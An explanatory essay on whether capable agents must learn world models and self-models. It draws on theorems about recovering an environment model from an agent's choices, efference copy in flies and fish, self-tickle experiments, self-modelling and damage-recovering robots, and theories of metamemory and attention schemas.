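The agent receives a goal made up of a sequence of sub-goals, each of which it must meet now, at the next step or eventually. The number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*, so "Clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to the charger" has a depth of three. A goal can also offer alternatives. The agent need not be perfect. A *failure rate* of 0.1 means that, for every goal up to some maximum depth, its chance of success is at least 90 percent of the best achievable chance.

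Suppose a raised threshold separates the kitchen from the hall, and the robot crosses it in 70 percent of attempts. A researcher who does not know this figure can find it as follows.

1. Give the robot an either-or goal: beep, then drive at the threshold ten times and cross it at most k times, *or* flash a light, then drive at it ten times and cross it more than k times.
2. Record whether the robot beeps or flashes. This first action commits it to one of the alternatives, and afterwards it can only keep returning to the threshold and trying again.
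3. Repeat with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and note the value at which the robot switches from flashing to beeping.

| k | Chance of at most k crossings | Chance of more than k | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | flash |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | flash |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | beep |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | beep |

The robot switches at 7, which is the median number of crossings in ten attempts, so the researcher estimates the probability at about 7/10. An imperfect robot might beep or flash wrongly when the two alternatives are nearly equal, but not when one is much better. In this example, the switch could move only if the robot's failure rate reached about 38 percent. The researcher recovers the whole function P by repeating the procedure for every state, action and possible result.

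More attempts give a finer estimate. For an agent with failure rate δ on goals up to depth n, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in a probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each attempt adds two sub-goals, and the opening beep or flash adds one, so 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51. With P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105. At depth 501, which allows 250 attempts, it is at most 0.033. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, the error at that depth is at most 0.1. For rare events, the error can be large relative to the probability. If P is 0.01, the bound at depth 501 with a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.007, so the agent could be wrong about the event's probability by a factor of two or more.

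The agent has to pursue goals with more than one step, because Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next state while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. To get into the hall at the next step, the robot needs to know which action gives it the best chance, but not how good that chance is. If all actions have the same effects, every action is equally good, whatever the probabilities are. The bets about the threshold, however, force the robot to compare the chance of crossing with a number.

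Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering. With 500 steps and goals built from up to 10 repetitions, the recovered probabilities were off by 0.17 on average. With 10,000 steps and up to 100 repetitions, they were off by 0.03. Raising the limit to 600 repetitions hardly helped, probably because the agents' estimates were slightly wrong. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank with depth at about the predicted rate.

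These agents planned with an explicit, learned model, and the procedure used only their choices. The experiment therefore shows that the extraction works on agents already known to have a model. The evidence that an agent built without a model must acquire one comes from the proof.

The agent must acquire an implicit model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues reply that a sufficiently general agent cannot avoid learning the information such a model would contain, but they do not claim that the agent stores it separately or plans with it. A huge table listing a first move for each goal would also meet the conditions if the moves were good enough. The premise is also demanding, since few people would reliably carry out an instruction with 501 parts.

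The recovered function describes the actual environment, whereas older theorems fit beliefs to behaviour and can assign beliefs even to an agent that acts at random. If we assume instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible *by its own estimates*, the same recovery procedure yields those estimates, including any mistakes.

In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. For example, if a kitchen window is steamed up whenever the air is damp, a robot that works only in that kitchen can do well by learning how both tend to change after each of its actions. It doesn't need to know whether the damp air causes the steam or the reverse until someone starts wiping the window. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly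 more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

### Random choices, hidden states and average performance

Two papers from 2026 remove some of these assumptions. The original proof requires an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows the agent to choose at random, as many trained agents do. The researcher then looks for the point at which beeping becomes more likely than flashing. At depth 501, with P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound on the error rises from 0.033 to about 0.046.

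The failure rate must also be below one half. A robot that chose between beeping and flashing by tossing a fair coin would succeed half of the time on every such goal, which is at least half as often as the best possible robot. Its failure rate would therefore never exceed one half, but we could learn nothing about the environment from its choices.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for an agent that doesn't randomise. Each goal offers two fixed sequences, such as three crossings in a row or five failures in a row. By varying the two lengths, the researcher can estimate the probability with an error that shrinks faster than in the original theorem.

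More surprisingly, the result extends to environments that the agent cannot fully see, and holds even for a robot whose sensors always give the same reading. This robot can wander at random until it has bumped into the threshold often enough, and because the goals have no deadline, wandering is as good as any other method. The only decision that takes intelligence is the first one, whether to beep or flash, and the robot must know the odds to make it well. It may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes attributes this oddity to goals that refer to the true states of the environment. If they referred only to what the robot observes, a robot with a constant reading could be perfect without knowing anything about the threshold. The result might also fail if the robot were penalised for taking too long.

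*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes that the agent does well on average, rather than on every goal. The proof treats each either-or goal as a bet. Suppose one side of a bet wins with probability 0.8. An agent that picks the worse side a fifth of the time wins 68 percent of its bets, which is 15 percent fewer than the 80 percent it would win by always picking the better side. If the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, the same error rate would reduce its wins by less than 1 percent. A low average loss therefore limits how often the agent can be wrong about lopsided bets, and those bets are enough to determine the probability approximately.

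Nayebi's version implies that an agent that cannot see everything but rarely loses its bets must remember whatever changes the odds. Suppose the robot passes the bedroom and hears either snoring or silence, then goes to the kitchen, which looks the same in both cases. If its internal state is the same too, it will bet the same way on whether the owner will appear in the next hour. But the better bet differs between the two cases, so the robot must be wrong in one of them. Nayebi derives further structure from other families of tasks. For example, an agent whose environment switches between regimes needs an internal state that tracks the current one.

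Nayebi also shows which levels of Pearl's hierarchy these results cover. If choosing an action amounts to setting it from outside, the recovered function can be used to answer questions about interventions, such as "If I vacuum now, will the owner wake?" It generally can't be used to answer counterfactual questions, because two models can agree about every intervention and still differ about what would have happened on a particular afternoon, as the two models of the nap did. Even if a robot won every bet about naps and thresholds, its choices would fit both models. The exception is an environment without chance, where each action in each state has only one possible result.

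### Where the agent itself is missing

The function that Richens and colleagues recover, P(s′ | s, a), takes the action as an input. It predicts what will happen if the robot drives at the threshold, but not whether the robot would do so.

Suppose two equally competent robots work in identical houses. Two routes to the charger are equally good, and one robot always goes left around the table while the other always goes right. A researcher who gives them enough either-or goals will recover the same function from both, up to small errors, because the houses are the same. The function therefore cannot contain the difference between the robots, so it does not help answer a choice counterfactual such as "Which way would you have gone if you had started in the hall?"

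A robot can use the function to work out the best action, but this predicts the robot's own choice only if it always takes the best action and no other action is equally good. The theorems also cover agents that fall short of optimal, and even a perfect model of the house contains no information about which mistakes the robot tends to make.

The policy contains the missing information. By giving the robot one goal after another and watching it act, the researcher learns the true answers to a series of choice counterfactuals about what the robot would do if it had each goal. The researcher then uses those answers to work out facts about thresholds. In Minsky's terms, the robot is a model of its own choices for the researcher. The proofs don't imply that the robot can run its own policy on made-up goals, or that it could use the results if it did.

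Some facts about the robot can enter the function P through the state. If the state includes the battery's charge, P covers how vacuuming drains the battery, just as it covers how mopping wets the floor. But the robot's goals have to depend on the charge because, as Nayebi remarks, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that make no difference to its goals. A robot that is always plugged in could meet all its goals without knowing anything about its battery. The robot's way of choosing actions cannot enter P as the charge does, because P must cover every action in every state, including actions the robot would never choose.

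Even when the goals test the robot's body, the function may not separate the body from the house. The figure of 0.7 for the threshold depends on both its height and the wheels' grip. If the robot begins to fail more often, it cannot tell from the old function whether its wheels have worn smooth or someone has laid a thicker strip across the doorway. To find out, it needs a model in which its wheels are a separate component.

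## Predicting the effects of one's own movements

The robot needs a model of what its movements normally do to tell worn wheels from a thicker strip in the doorway. A *forward model* predicts the sensory result of a motor command before that result arrives. Its predictions help to separate the effects of the robot's own actions from those of other causes, in four steps.

1. The robot sends a command to its wheels, for example to drive forward 30 centimetres.
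2. A copy of the command goes to the forward model.
3. The forward model predicts what the sensors will register. In this case, the distance to the nearest object ahead should fall by 30 centimetres.
4. The robot subtracts the prediction from the actual reading and credits the difference to the world.

If the distance falls by 50 centimetres instead of the predicted 30, the other 20 must come from something else, such as a cat walking towards the robot. But step 4 assumes that the prediction was right, and the subtraction is only as accurate as the forward model. If the wheels slip and the distance falls by only 20 centimetres, a robot that relies on its forward model will wrongly infer that the object is moving away.

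### Flies, fish and copied commands

The idea goes back to *Das Reafferenzprinzip* (1950), in which von Holst and Mittelstaedt asked why a fly can turn at all. When its surroundings move to the right, a fly turns right to follow them, which keeps its view steady. When the fly itself turns left, its view also moves to the right, so the reflex should turn it back, but it doesn't.

The fly might switch the reflex off whenever it moves, or it might subtract the sweep it expects. *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) describes how von Holst and Mittelstaedt decided between these explanations by rotating a fly's head 180 degrees, which reversed the direction of the sweep. If the reflex were off during movement, the reversal would make no difference. But the fly circled continuously as soon as it began to turn.

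Subtracting the motion the fly expects from the motion it sees explains the circling. Suppose the fly turns left at a speed that normally makes the view sweep right by 1 unit. A normal fly expects +1 and sees +1, so the difference is 0. The fly with the rotated head expects +1 but sees −1, so the difference is −2. It responds as if its surroundings were rushing to the left, so it turns further left, and the error continues.

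Von Holst and Mittelstaedt called the internal signal an *efference copy*. The same year, the neuropsychologist Roger Sperry independently rotated one eye of a swellfish, covered the other, and saw similar circling. He called the signal a *corollary discharge*. Kim, Fenk and colleagues later recorded from the motion-sensitive cells behind this reflex in flying fruit flies and found inputs that silence the cells during rapid turns (*Direction-specific silencing of the Drosophila gaze stabilization system*, 2016).

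A copied command can also block sensory input without predicting it, which is much simpler. Crayfish escape from a touch by flipping their tails, and the flip stimulates their touch sensors. Fukutomi and Carlson describe a signal from the tail-flip circuit that blocks the connection between those sensors and the next neurons in the escape pathway, so that one flip does not set off another. The signal is a self-representation because it stands for the animal's own movement, but it could indicate only whether the tail is flipping. A household robot that ignored its microphone while vacuuming would have a similarly limited self-model.

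Ordinary feedback is also easy to mistake for a copied command, since a moving animal feels itself move. Experimenters can separate the two by preventing the movement. In crickets, a neuron involved in detecting rushing air receives inhibition whenever the leg nerve fires in bursts, even when the animal's legs are kept from moving. The inhibition must therefore come from the command.

Self-caused sensation is sometimes useful. African mormyrid fish send out electric pulses. A fish's own pulses are noise when it is listening to its neighbours, but a useful signal when it is feeling its way around by the distortions in its own electric field. *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution* accordingly treats acting and sensing the result as a central part of perception, not just a disturbance the nervous system has to correct.

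### When the senses are too slow

A robot that drives at 50 centimetres per second and receives its camera images 0.2 seconds late sees the room from 10 centimetres behind its true position. Animals have the same problem. Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan (1995), in *Internal Model for Sensorimotor Integration*, argue that sensory feedback is too slow to control rapid movements, and that a forward model would let the brain act on an estimate of the outcome before that feedback arrives. The model could also help the brain learn, by converting errors in the outcome into corrections to the command, and rehearse actions without performing them.

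This shows that a forward model would be useful, but not that people have one. To find out, Wolpert and colleagues had eight men move one hand in the dark. Each man saw his arm for two seconds, the light went out, and he moved his hand slowly to the left or right until he heard a tone. He then used a trackball in the other hand to place a cursor where he thought his unseen thumb was. Motors sometimes pushed the moving hand along, sometimes resisted it, and sometimes did neither. Each man did this 300 times.

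The men overestimated how far they had moved. The average error grew to 0.9 centimetres after one second of movement and then slowly shrank. The spread of their guesses also grew for about a second and then levelled off. A helping force made the overestimate larger and a resisting force made it smaller, but neither changed the spread.

Wolpert and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a Kalman filter, a standard method of estimating a changing quantity from noisy evidence. If x̂ is the estimated position and velocity of the hand, the estimate changes at the rate

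Ax̂ + Bu + K(y − Cx̂).

The first two terms are the forward model, which predicts the hand's motion from its estimated state and the force u acting on it. The last term corrects the estimate using the difference between the sensation y and the predicted sensation Cx̂, and K sets how much weight the correction gets. At first the person has just seen the arm, so the forward model's estimate is good and gets most of the weight. As its errors accumulate, the weight shifts to the senses.

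By their calculations, a person with no sensation from the arm would become steadily more wrong, and a person with no forward model would underestimate the distance. Only combining the two gives an overestimate that rises and then falls. They improved the fit by making the forward model exaggerate the effect of force, so the experiment is not independent evidence for that exaggeration. The timing of the rise and fall is stronger evidence. A good fit shows that people estimate *as if* they combined a forward model with sensation, but not where or how the brain stores such a model.

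This calculation uses a very simple model of the self. In *Forward dynamic models in human motor control*, a companion paper, Wolpert and colleagues represent the hand as a 4-kilogram mass that moves along a line against friction. Such a model could predict where the hand will be in half a second, but it could not explain why the person moved it.

### Why it is hard to tickle oneself

A forward model should also make self-produced touch feel different from other touch, because only self-produced touch comes with a motor command that the model can use to predict it. Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999), in *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli*, tested this with two robots. A person moved the arm of one robot with the left hand, and the second robot turned the movement into a stroke on the right palm. In the comparison condition, a robot produced the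 stroke on its own. People consistently rated the strokes they had caused as less tickly, less intense and less pleasant.

Placing a robot between the hand and the palm also let the experimenters delay the stroke. The hand made the same movement and the palm received the same touch, but participants rated the touch as more ticklish as the delay increased from 0 to 200 milliseconds. This suggests that people predict when the touch will come, because if movement simply dulled all touch for a while, the late strokes should have felt dull too.

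Brain scans offer partial support. *Attenuation of Self-Generated Tactile Sensations Is Predictive, not Postdictive* reviews a scanning experiment in which a touch on the left hand produced less activity in areas that process touch when the person's right hand had caused it. Activity also fell in part of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, where several theories place the forward model. But the touch areas were equally active whether or not a movement of the right hand produced a touch, which looks like a general damping of touch during movement. Only activity in the cerebellum differed between the two kinds of movement.

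The same paper gives more direct evidence of prediction. A tap on one finger feels weaker when a person expects to have caused it by tapping with the other hand, even if the two fingers unexpectedly fail to make contact. Without contact, the person has not caused the tap, so the brain cannot be reducing the sensation after working out that they did.

*The extraordinary enigma of ordinary tickle behavior* reports that 98 percent of people feel touch as weaker when they produce it themselves. The explanation is less settled. In an experiment by Weiskrantz and colleagues, described in *Tickle me, I think I might be dreaming!*, people held a tickling device while either they or someone else moved their hand. When someone else moved it, there was no motor command to copy, yet the tickle felt weaker than one given entirely by another person, though stronger than one they produced themselves. Feeling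 one's hand move therefore helps weaken the tickle even without a motor command.

*The human tickle response and mechanisms of self-tickle suppression* reports that people who tickled themselves while someone else was tickling them felt the other person's tickling less, although they could not predict the other person's touch from their own motor commands. The paper proposes that a more general inhibition of touch is responsible. This explains the result better than precise prediction does, but precise prediction better explains the effect of the delay, so tickling probably involves both.

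### Robots that work out their own bodies

An engineer can give a robot a forward model made of measurements and equations, but the model becomes wrong when a leg breaks. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, built a four-legged robot that works out the structure of its own body by experiment and does so again after damage.

The robot had eight motorised joints and could sense how far its main body tilted. It began with a random movement and recorded the tilt. A program then searched for 15 candidate bodies that would have tilted in the same way. Next, the program looked for the movement whose predicted results differed most across the 15 candidates, and the robot carried it out. The result was evidence against some candidates, and the program improved the rest. This cycle continued until the robot had made 16 movements.

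The household robot could use this method in the doorway. It has two candidate explanations for its trouble and a choice of tests.

| Test | If the wheels have worn smooth | If someone has laid a thicker strip |
|---|---|---|
| Drive at the threshold again | often fails | often fails |
| Brake hard on the kitchen tiles | skids | stops normally |

Trying the threshold again would be a waste of time because both explanations predict the same result. Braking on the tiles would show which one is right.

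Choosing movements in this way helped the four-legged robot find the correct arrangement of its parts, which it did in 13 of 30 runs. When it chose movements at random, it succeeded 7 times if it made all the movements before modelling and 8 times if it alternated between moving and modelling. All three methods used 16 movements and about the same amount of computing.

The robot could not check its model against its real body, but it could check whether its candidate models agreed with each other. Agreement was a moderately good sign of accuracy, with a correlation of 0.425 between disagreement and error across the 30 runs. The researchers therefore took the model from the run with the most agreement and used it to plan 30 ways of moving forward. When the robot tried them, it generally moved forward, though not exactly as far as predicted, whereas random movements took it in no consistent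 direction.

Then the researchers removed the lower part of one leg. The robot started from its best model and had to re-estimate only the sizes of its limbs. The damaged leg's true length was 9.7 centimetres, and after 16 movements the robot's estimate was off by 2.2 centimetres on average. With random movements, the average error was 5.6 or 4.6 centimetres, again depending on whether the robot alternated. The robot then used the corrected model to plan a new gait. Scientific American described the original gait as somewhat like an inchworm's and the new one as a hobble. Bongard and colleagues show one example of the new gait but do not measure how much of its speed the robot regained.

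The robot worked out its own self-model, but its designers supplied the physics and a limited range of possible bodies. *Automated Synthesis of Body Schema using Multiple Sensor Modalities* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes what an earlier version received in advance: a physics simulator, a description of its main body, and the information that it had eight other parts, each a solid cylinder. For each part, the robot had to find which other part it was attached to, on which side, how the hinge turned and how long the part was. With randomly chosen poses, only one run in ten got every attachment and hinge right.

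### When a separate model of the body pays off

Later robots learned the physics as well. In 2019, Kwiatkowski and Lipson built a robot that learned a model of itself from data and used it to plan a variety of tasks. In *On the Origins of Self-Modeling*, Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022) asked when learning a self-model is worthwhile. They collected data from random movements of six simulated robots. One program learned to walk directly from the data, while another used the same amount of data to learn a model of how the robot moves and then practised walking inside that model.

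With 1,000 recorded states, the second method's advantage grew with the number of ways the robot's body could move. The correlation was strong (R² = 0.90) but based on only six robots. On a real robot with 12 motors and 6,000 recorded states, the researchers report a 3,000 percent improvement. A simulated robot also learned to jump by practising inside the model it had used for walking, without new data about its movements.

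Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that a simple animal with few tasks can manage with a single set of habits, whereas a complex one gains from separating what it knows about itself from what it knows about everything else. Their experiment supports only part of this, because it compares having a model with not having one, and the model covers the body and the floor together. Testing the value of separating them would require moving the robot to ice or sand and seeing whether it could keep what it had learned about its legs.

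Recent robots learn the shape of their bodies from images. One such system, FFKSM, uses three neural networks to relate joint positions to the space the body fills. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) notes that FFKSM depends on clean outlines of the robot against a white background, and adds steps that remove noise and pick out the robot in cluttered scenes.

A robot among other robots must first identify which body is its own. The humanoid in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) looks through an external camera at a scene containing people and other robots. It compares the visible bodies with its 29 joint angles and the direction it is facing, and selects the body whose shape matches. It then learns from images of that body a model that estimates whether the body would occupy a given point in space in a given pose. It does this without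 being given measurements of its limbs or told which body to watch. The robot can use the model's estimates to reach for things and avoid collisions.

A model can reproduce a robot's appearance and still be wrong about how its joints work. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, therefore learn the robot's appearance and which parts move together from images, but locate the axes of its joints from a few measured positions of the arm's tip. On a real six-joint arm, the learned model predicted the tip's position with a median error of 6.4 millimetres. A conventional model based on the arm's design had an error of 11.7 millimetres, even after calibration. This difference suggests that a self-model can be worth learning even when the designer's drawings are available and the robot is undamaged. In simulation, the learned models were good enough for an arm to pick up and place objects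 and for a four-legged robot to walk.

### Recovering without a diagnosis

An injured dog appears to start limping without first diagnosing its injury. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a six-legged robot that similarly recovers from damage by trying out ways of walking, without working out what is wrong.

Before the robot is damaged, a program tests millions of movements on a simulation of the intact robot. It keeps the fastest gait for each pattern of leg use, meaning the share of time each leg touches the ground. This produces a map of about 13,000 gaits with their predicted speeds. When the robot detects that it has slowed down, it picks a promising gait from the map, tries it and measures its speed with a camera. If the gait is slower than predicted, the robot also lowers its predictions for similar gaits, so a single trial can rule out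 many of them. It stops when it finds a gait that reaches at least 90 percent of the highest speed still predicted for any gait on the map.

Cully and colleagues ran the method 40 times in each condition. The table gives the median speeds of the gaits the method found, next to those of a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition | Standard gait (metres per second) | Gait found by trials (metres per second) |
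|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

After damage, the search typically took eight trials and about a minute. The same method worked for a robot arm with each of 14 combinations of stuck and misaligned joints.

This is good evidence that a robot can recover without diagnosing itself, but weaker evidence that it can do so without a self-model. The robot's designers supplied a detailed model of its body in the simulator, and the map summarizes what that model implies. One can also use the map to answer questions about the robot's abilities, such as how fast it would walk if it barely used its middle legs. That makes the map a self-model in Minsky's sense, though it covers only walking speed.

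The updated map contains some information about the damage. After the robot lost its middle left leg, the fast gaits that remained on the map were mostly those that used that leg least. An engineer could guess from this which leg was missing, but the robot had no procedure for doing so. It could not have used the information to decide, for example, which side to carry a load on.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a later method, Reset-free Trial and Error, which brings back an explicit model of the damage. It also starts from a map of gaits made in advance, but it learns how each action turns out on the damaged robot and uses this to plan several actions ahead. A list of fast gaits is not enough to plan a route, because the robot must predict where each action will leave it.

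Some walking robots adapt without stopping for trials. Engineers train their controllers in simulation on many bodies that differ in weight, motor strength and other properties, and give each controller a memory of its recent commands and their results. Suppose two of these bodies produce the same sensor readings at some moment, but one has a weak front leg and should take a shorter step. By Nayebi's argument about snoring and silence, a controller that walks well with both must remember which one it has, so its memory contains information about the body, at least where that information affects the next step. Other parts of the robot may not be able to use this information to identify the weak leg.

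These robots differ mainly in who made the self-model and how widely the robot can use it.

| Robot | What its designers supply | What the robot learns about itself | What it can use this for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot of Bongard and colleagues | physics simulator, range of possible bodies | arrangement and size of its limbs | planning new movements |
| Humanoid that finds itself on camera | joint sensors, camera, learning method | which body is its own and what space it fills | reaching, avoiding collisions |
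| Six-legged robot of Cully and colleagues | simulator of the intact robot | which gaits still work | choosing a gait |
| Walking controller with a memory | simulator with many bodies | whatever affects its next step | taking the next step |

None of these cases shows that a robot can adapt to damage quickly without any information about its own body. A robot can start without such information and learn purely by physical trial and error, but Bongard and colleagues estimate that this takes hundreds or thousands of tests.

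### A network that learns which changes it caused

The designers of all these robots decided that the body was worth modelling. Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, examined how a system that only predicts its inputs might come to distinguish its own effects from other events. The system is a small neural network whose memory never resets. It predicts a signal made of four noisy waves, and Ye added one feature at a time.

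1. At first the network only predicts. Its internal state settles into a stable pattern.
2. The network's output now changes one of the four waves. When Ye later disconnects the output, the network regains 74.8 percent of its usual accuracy. A control network, whose "actions" are random noise with the same statistics, regains 57.2 percent.
3. Ye tries to read from the network's state whether it acted in the last 50 steps. Even after training aimed at making this readable, the test detects only 12.3 percent of the periods just after an action.
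4. The network receives one more input, a fading record of how strongly it has been acting. Detection rises to 56.5 percent.
5. The network learns to choose its actions. This works most reliably if it has first learned to perceive, and detection then reaches 66.3 percent.
6. Ye measures how much it helps to know the action.

The last stage measures *agency gain*, which is the error of a predictor that does not receive the action minus the error of one that does. If the household robot predicts the noise level in the room with an error of 10 when it ignores whether it is vacuuming, and 2 when it takes this into account, its agency gain is 8, or 80 percent of the original error. In the network, the error fell by 80.7 percent.

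Without the fading record of past actions, the reduction was 81.1 percent, almost the same as with it. The predictor receives the current action directly, so it can allow for that action whether or not the network keeps a readable record of having acted. The most useful finding for the question of whether agents need self-models is that a system can predict the effects of its actions very well without being able to report that it has just acted. Stage 4 is less surprising, since the extra input is itself a record of recent action.

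Ye also reports that a self-representation lasts only while it is useful for prediction. Extra training taught one network to represent whether it was currently acting, and taught a control network to represent the same thing about actions unrelated to its own state. Both reached over 90 percent accuracy. Ye then ended the extra training and ran the networks for another 5,000 steps. Accuracy stayed at 94.9 percent in the first network but fell to 53.9 percent, close to guessing, in the control.

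The difference is striking, but it does not show that a network keeps the representation "only while useful", because Ye had frozen all the connections before those final steps and neither network could learn or unlearn anything. More probably, the control's representation was fragile and failed as the network's internal state drifted. Most of the figures also come from a single run on artificial signals. The experiment suggests that a system's representation of its own actions is more robust when those actions have real effects, but larger systems may behave differently.

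Detecting one's own effects also does not guarantee learning from them. In *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work*, Han (2026) compared two versions of a simple agent with practically the same agency gain (0.825 and 0.828). In one version, harm that the agent recognised as its own doing also changed its lasting habits. Both versions avoided the harmful action while they remembered the episodes. After Han erased the memories, the version with changed habits still avoided the action in every run, and the other never did. This result was nearly guaranteed, because Han had switched off lasting learning in the second version. In a more informative test, Han kept the learning but removed the condition that the agent must have caused the harm. In a network of simulated spiking neurons, the agent then failed to acquire the habit.

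### Does adaptation favour representing oneself as a cause?

In *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett argues on theoretical grounds that adaptation leads organisms to represent themselves as causes. He starts from the claim that the best rule for adaptability is the *weakest* one that accounts for experience, meaning the one that commits to the least detail and so fits the most situations. Suppose the household robot has been scolded twice for vacuuming during a nap, both times on a Tuesday. "Don't vacuum during naps" and "Don't vacuum during naps on Tuesdays" both fit its experience, but the first is weaker because it doesn't specify a day. Bennett argues that natural selection favours organisms that find the weakest such rule.

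Suppose the robot sometimes feels a jolt. When the cat runs into it, the robot registers only the jolt, but when the robot drives into a chair, it also registers its own command to the wheels. Anything present when the robot acts and absent when it only observes can identify the robot as the cause. Bennett calls this a *causal identity* and compares it to how animals distinguish sensations they cause from other sensations.

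A causal identity could be very specific, such as "a command to the left wheel, on carpet, near a chair". A weaker one, such as "a command of mine", also covers commands that spill water or slam doors. A learner that prefers weak rules will therefore tend to represent itself in general terms, as the one who acted. The paper supports this step with a formal proposition that the learner will select a causal identity with nothing superfluous in it if all its interventions share at least one distinguishing mark.

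Each part of the argument depends on an assumption. The preference for weak rules makes sense if new situations are varied, but in a house where only Tuesday naps matter, the more specific rule would work better. The distinction between causing and observing must also matter for the organism's goals, because a robot that never has to respond differently to its own jolts and the cat's does not need to tell them apart.

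The argument's most demanding assumption is the shared mark. Ye's network influenced its own input from stage 2 onwards, but its state held hardly any readable trace of recent action until Ye added an input that recorded its actions. A learner cannot select a mark it cannot represent. Animals that send copies of their motor commands to their senses have such a mark, so the argument is more plausible for them than for an arbitrary learning system.

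Even if every assumption holds, the resulting representation of the self is fairly limited. In the paper, an organism, Alice, can construct a causal identity for another organism, Bob, in the same way, from the difference between events he causes and events he does not. Alice can then recognise when Bob has caused something. But to predict what he would do in a new situation, she would need to know how he chooses, and the same is true of predicting her own actions.

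## Controlling one's own attention, memory and effort

A household robot looking for its owner's keys has to decide where to point its camera, whether to trust its memory of where it last saw them, and when to give up. These decisions control the robot's own processing more than its body or the house. One might argue that a system that controls its own processing must have a model of that processing, and so of itself, because a good regulator has a model of whatever it regulates.

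In *Metamemory*, the psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990) divided the mind into an object level, which learns and remembers, and a meta-level, which supervises it. The meta-level *monitors* the object level by receiving information from it and *controls* it by sending information back. They held that the meta-level contains a dynamic model of the object level, and cited Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem as their reason.

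In Nelson and Narens's account, a student learning vocabulary first decides how well she needs to know each word. She studies a word, judges how well she knows it, and moves on once that judgment reaches her standard. If she misjudges, she stops too early or too late. In one experiment, people studied each item until they were sure they would remember it, but then recalled only 49 percent. They may have been judging each item while it was still fresh in short-term memory, and recall from short-term memory is a poor guide to later recall. In preliminary results that Nelson and Narens mention, people judged more accurately after a short delay, when they had to retrieve the item from long-term memory.

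### What self-regulation implies

The good regulator theorem is too weak to support the argument, because it counts even a fixed response as a model. A computer chip that halves its speed above 90 degrees would qualify, though it can't answer any questions about itself. The argument also uses "itself" in more than one sense. The meta-level models the object level, but nothing in the scheme models the meta-level, so even a sound version of the argument would show only that one part of the system has a model of another.

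Virgo and colleagues draw almost the opposite conclusion from their own theorem, that a system that regulates itself well must have a model of its *environment*. Suppose every point in the house is less than 20 metres from the charger, and the robot uses one unit of charge per metre and turns for home when it has 20 units left. It never runs flat, so it regulates itself well. Although the robot is regulating its own charge, an observer can assign it a belief about the house. When it is heading home with 15 units left, the belief is that the charger is less than 15 metres away, and one metre later, with 14 units left, that it is less than 14 metres away.

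An observer could also draw the agent's boundary around the control software alone, leaving the battery outside. The same theorem would then attribute beliefs about the battery to the software. Virgo and colleagues treat the boundary as the observer's choice, so this approach yields a self-model only if the observer chooses a boundary like this one.

The argument that a self-model is necessary needs another premise, that the system faces tasks it can do well only by telling its own internal states apart. For example, a quiz contestant may have to press a buzzer before answering. The question sounds the same whether or not she knows the answer, but she should press only if she does. By Nayebi's argument about snoring and silence, the part of her that decides whether to press must therefore be in a different state when she knows the answer than when she doesn't. People are fairly good at judging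 whether they will recall an answer, and Nelson and Narens report that they can make this judgment faster than they can recall the answer itself.

But the contestant may need only one signal, such as a feeling of familiarity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry *Metacognition* explains that ease of processing information often accompanies correct recall, but in hurried reasoning it creates an illusion of being right. A feeling like this is a self-representation that she can use to answer one question about her memory. She would need a richer model if the rules also rewarded her for knowing how long recall would take or whether a hint would help.

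### A model of attention

Attention schema theory applies the control argument to attention. In *The attention schema theory*, Graziano and Webb (2015) describe attention as a competition between signals in the brain. A loud bang can win automatically, while someone looking for keys can bias the competition in favour of small metal objects. Graziano and Webb propose that a simplified model of attention, the *attention schema*, helps the brain control this bias, just as a model of the body helps it control movement. As an example of the body model, they describe women who wore feathered hats and learned to get through doors without hitting the feathers, because their model of the body had grown to include the hat.

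The attention schema leaves out neurons and competing signals. It depicts attention as something that can take hold of an object and make it available for action. Graziano and Webb think this simplified picture is why people believe they have a nonphysical awareness, much as Minsky traced the belief in a separate mind to the way people's self-models are organised. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) treats the claim that the brain has an attention schema and the claim that this schema explains awareness as separate abductive inferences (inferences to a cause that would explain the evidence). One could accept the first and still doubt the second.

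Evidence from humans shows that a stimulus people do not consciously notice can still attract their attention, but they are then unable to sustain that attention, suppress it, or shift it to one side. The theory predicts this if awareness of a stimulus indicates that the brain is modelling its attention to that stimulus. However, a faint stimulus might also produce a signal too weak for either awareness or deliberate control, in which case no model would be needed to explain the link between them.

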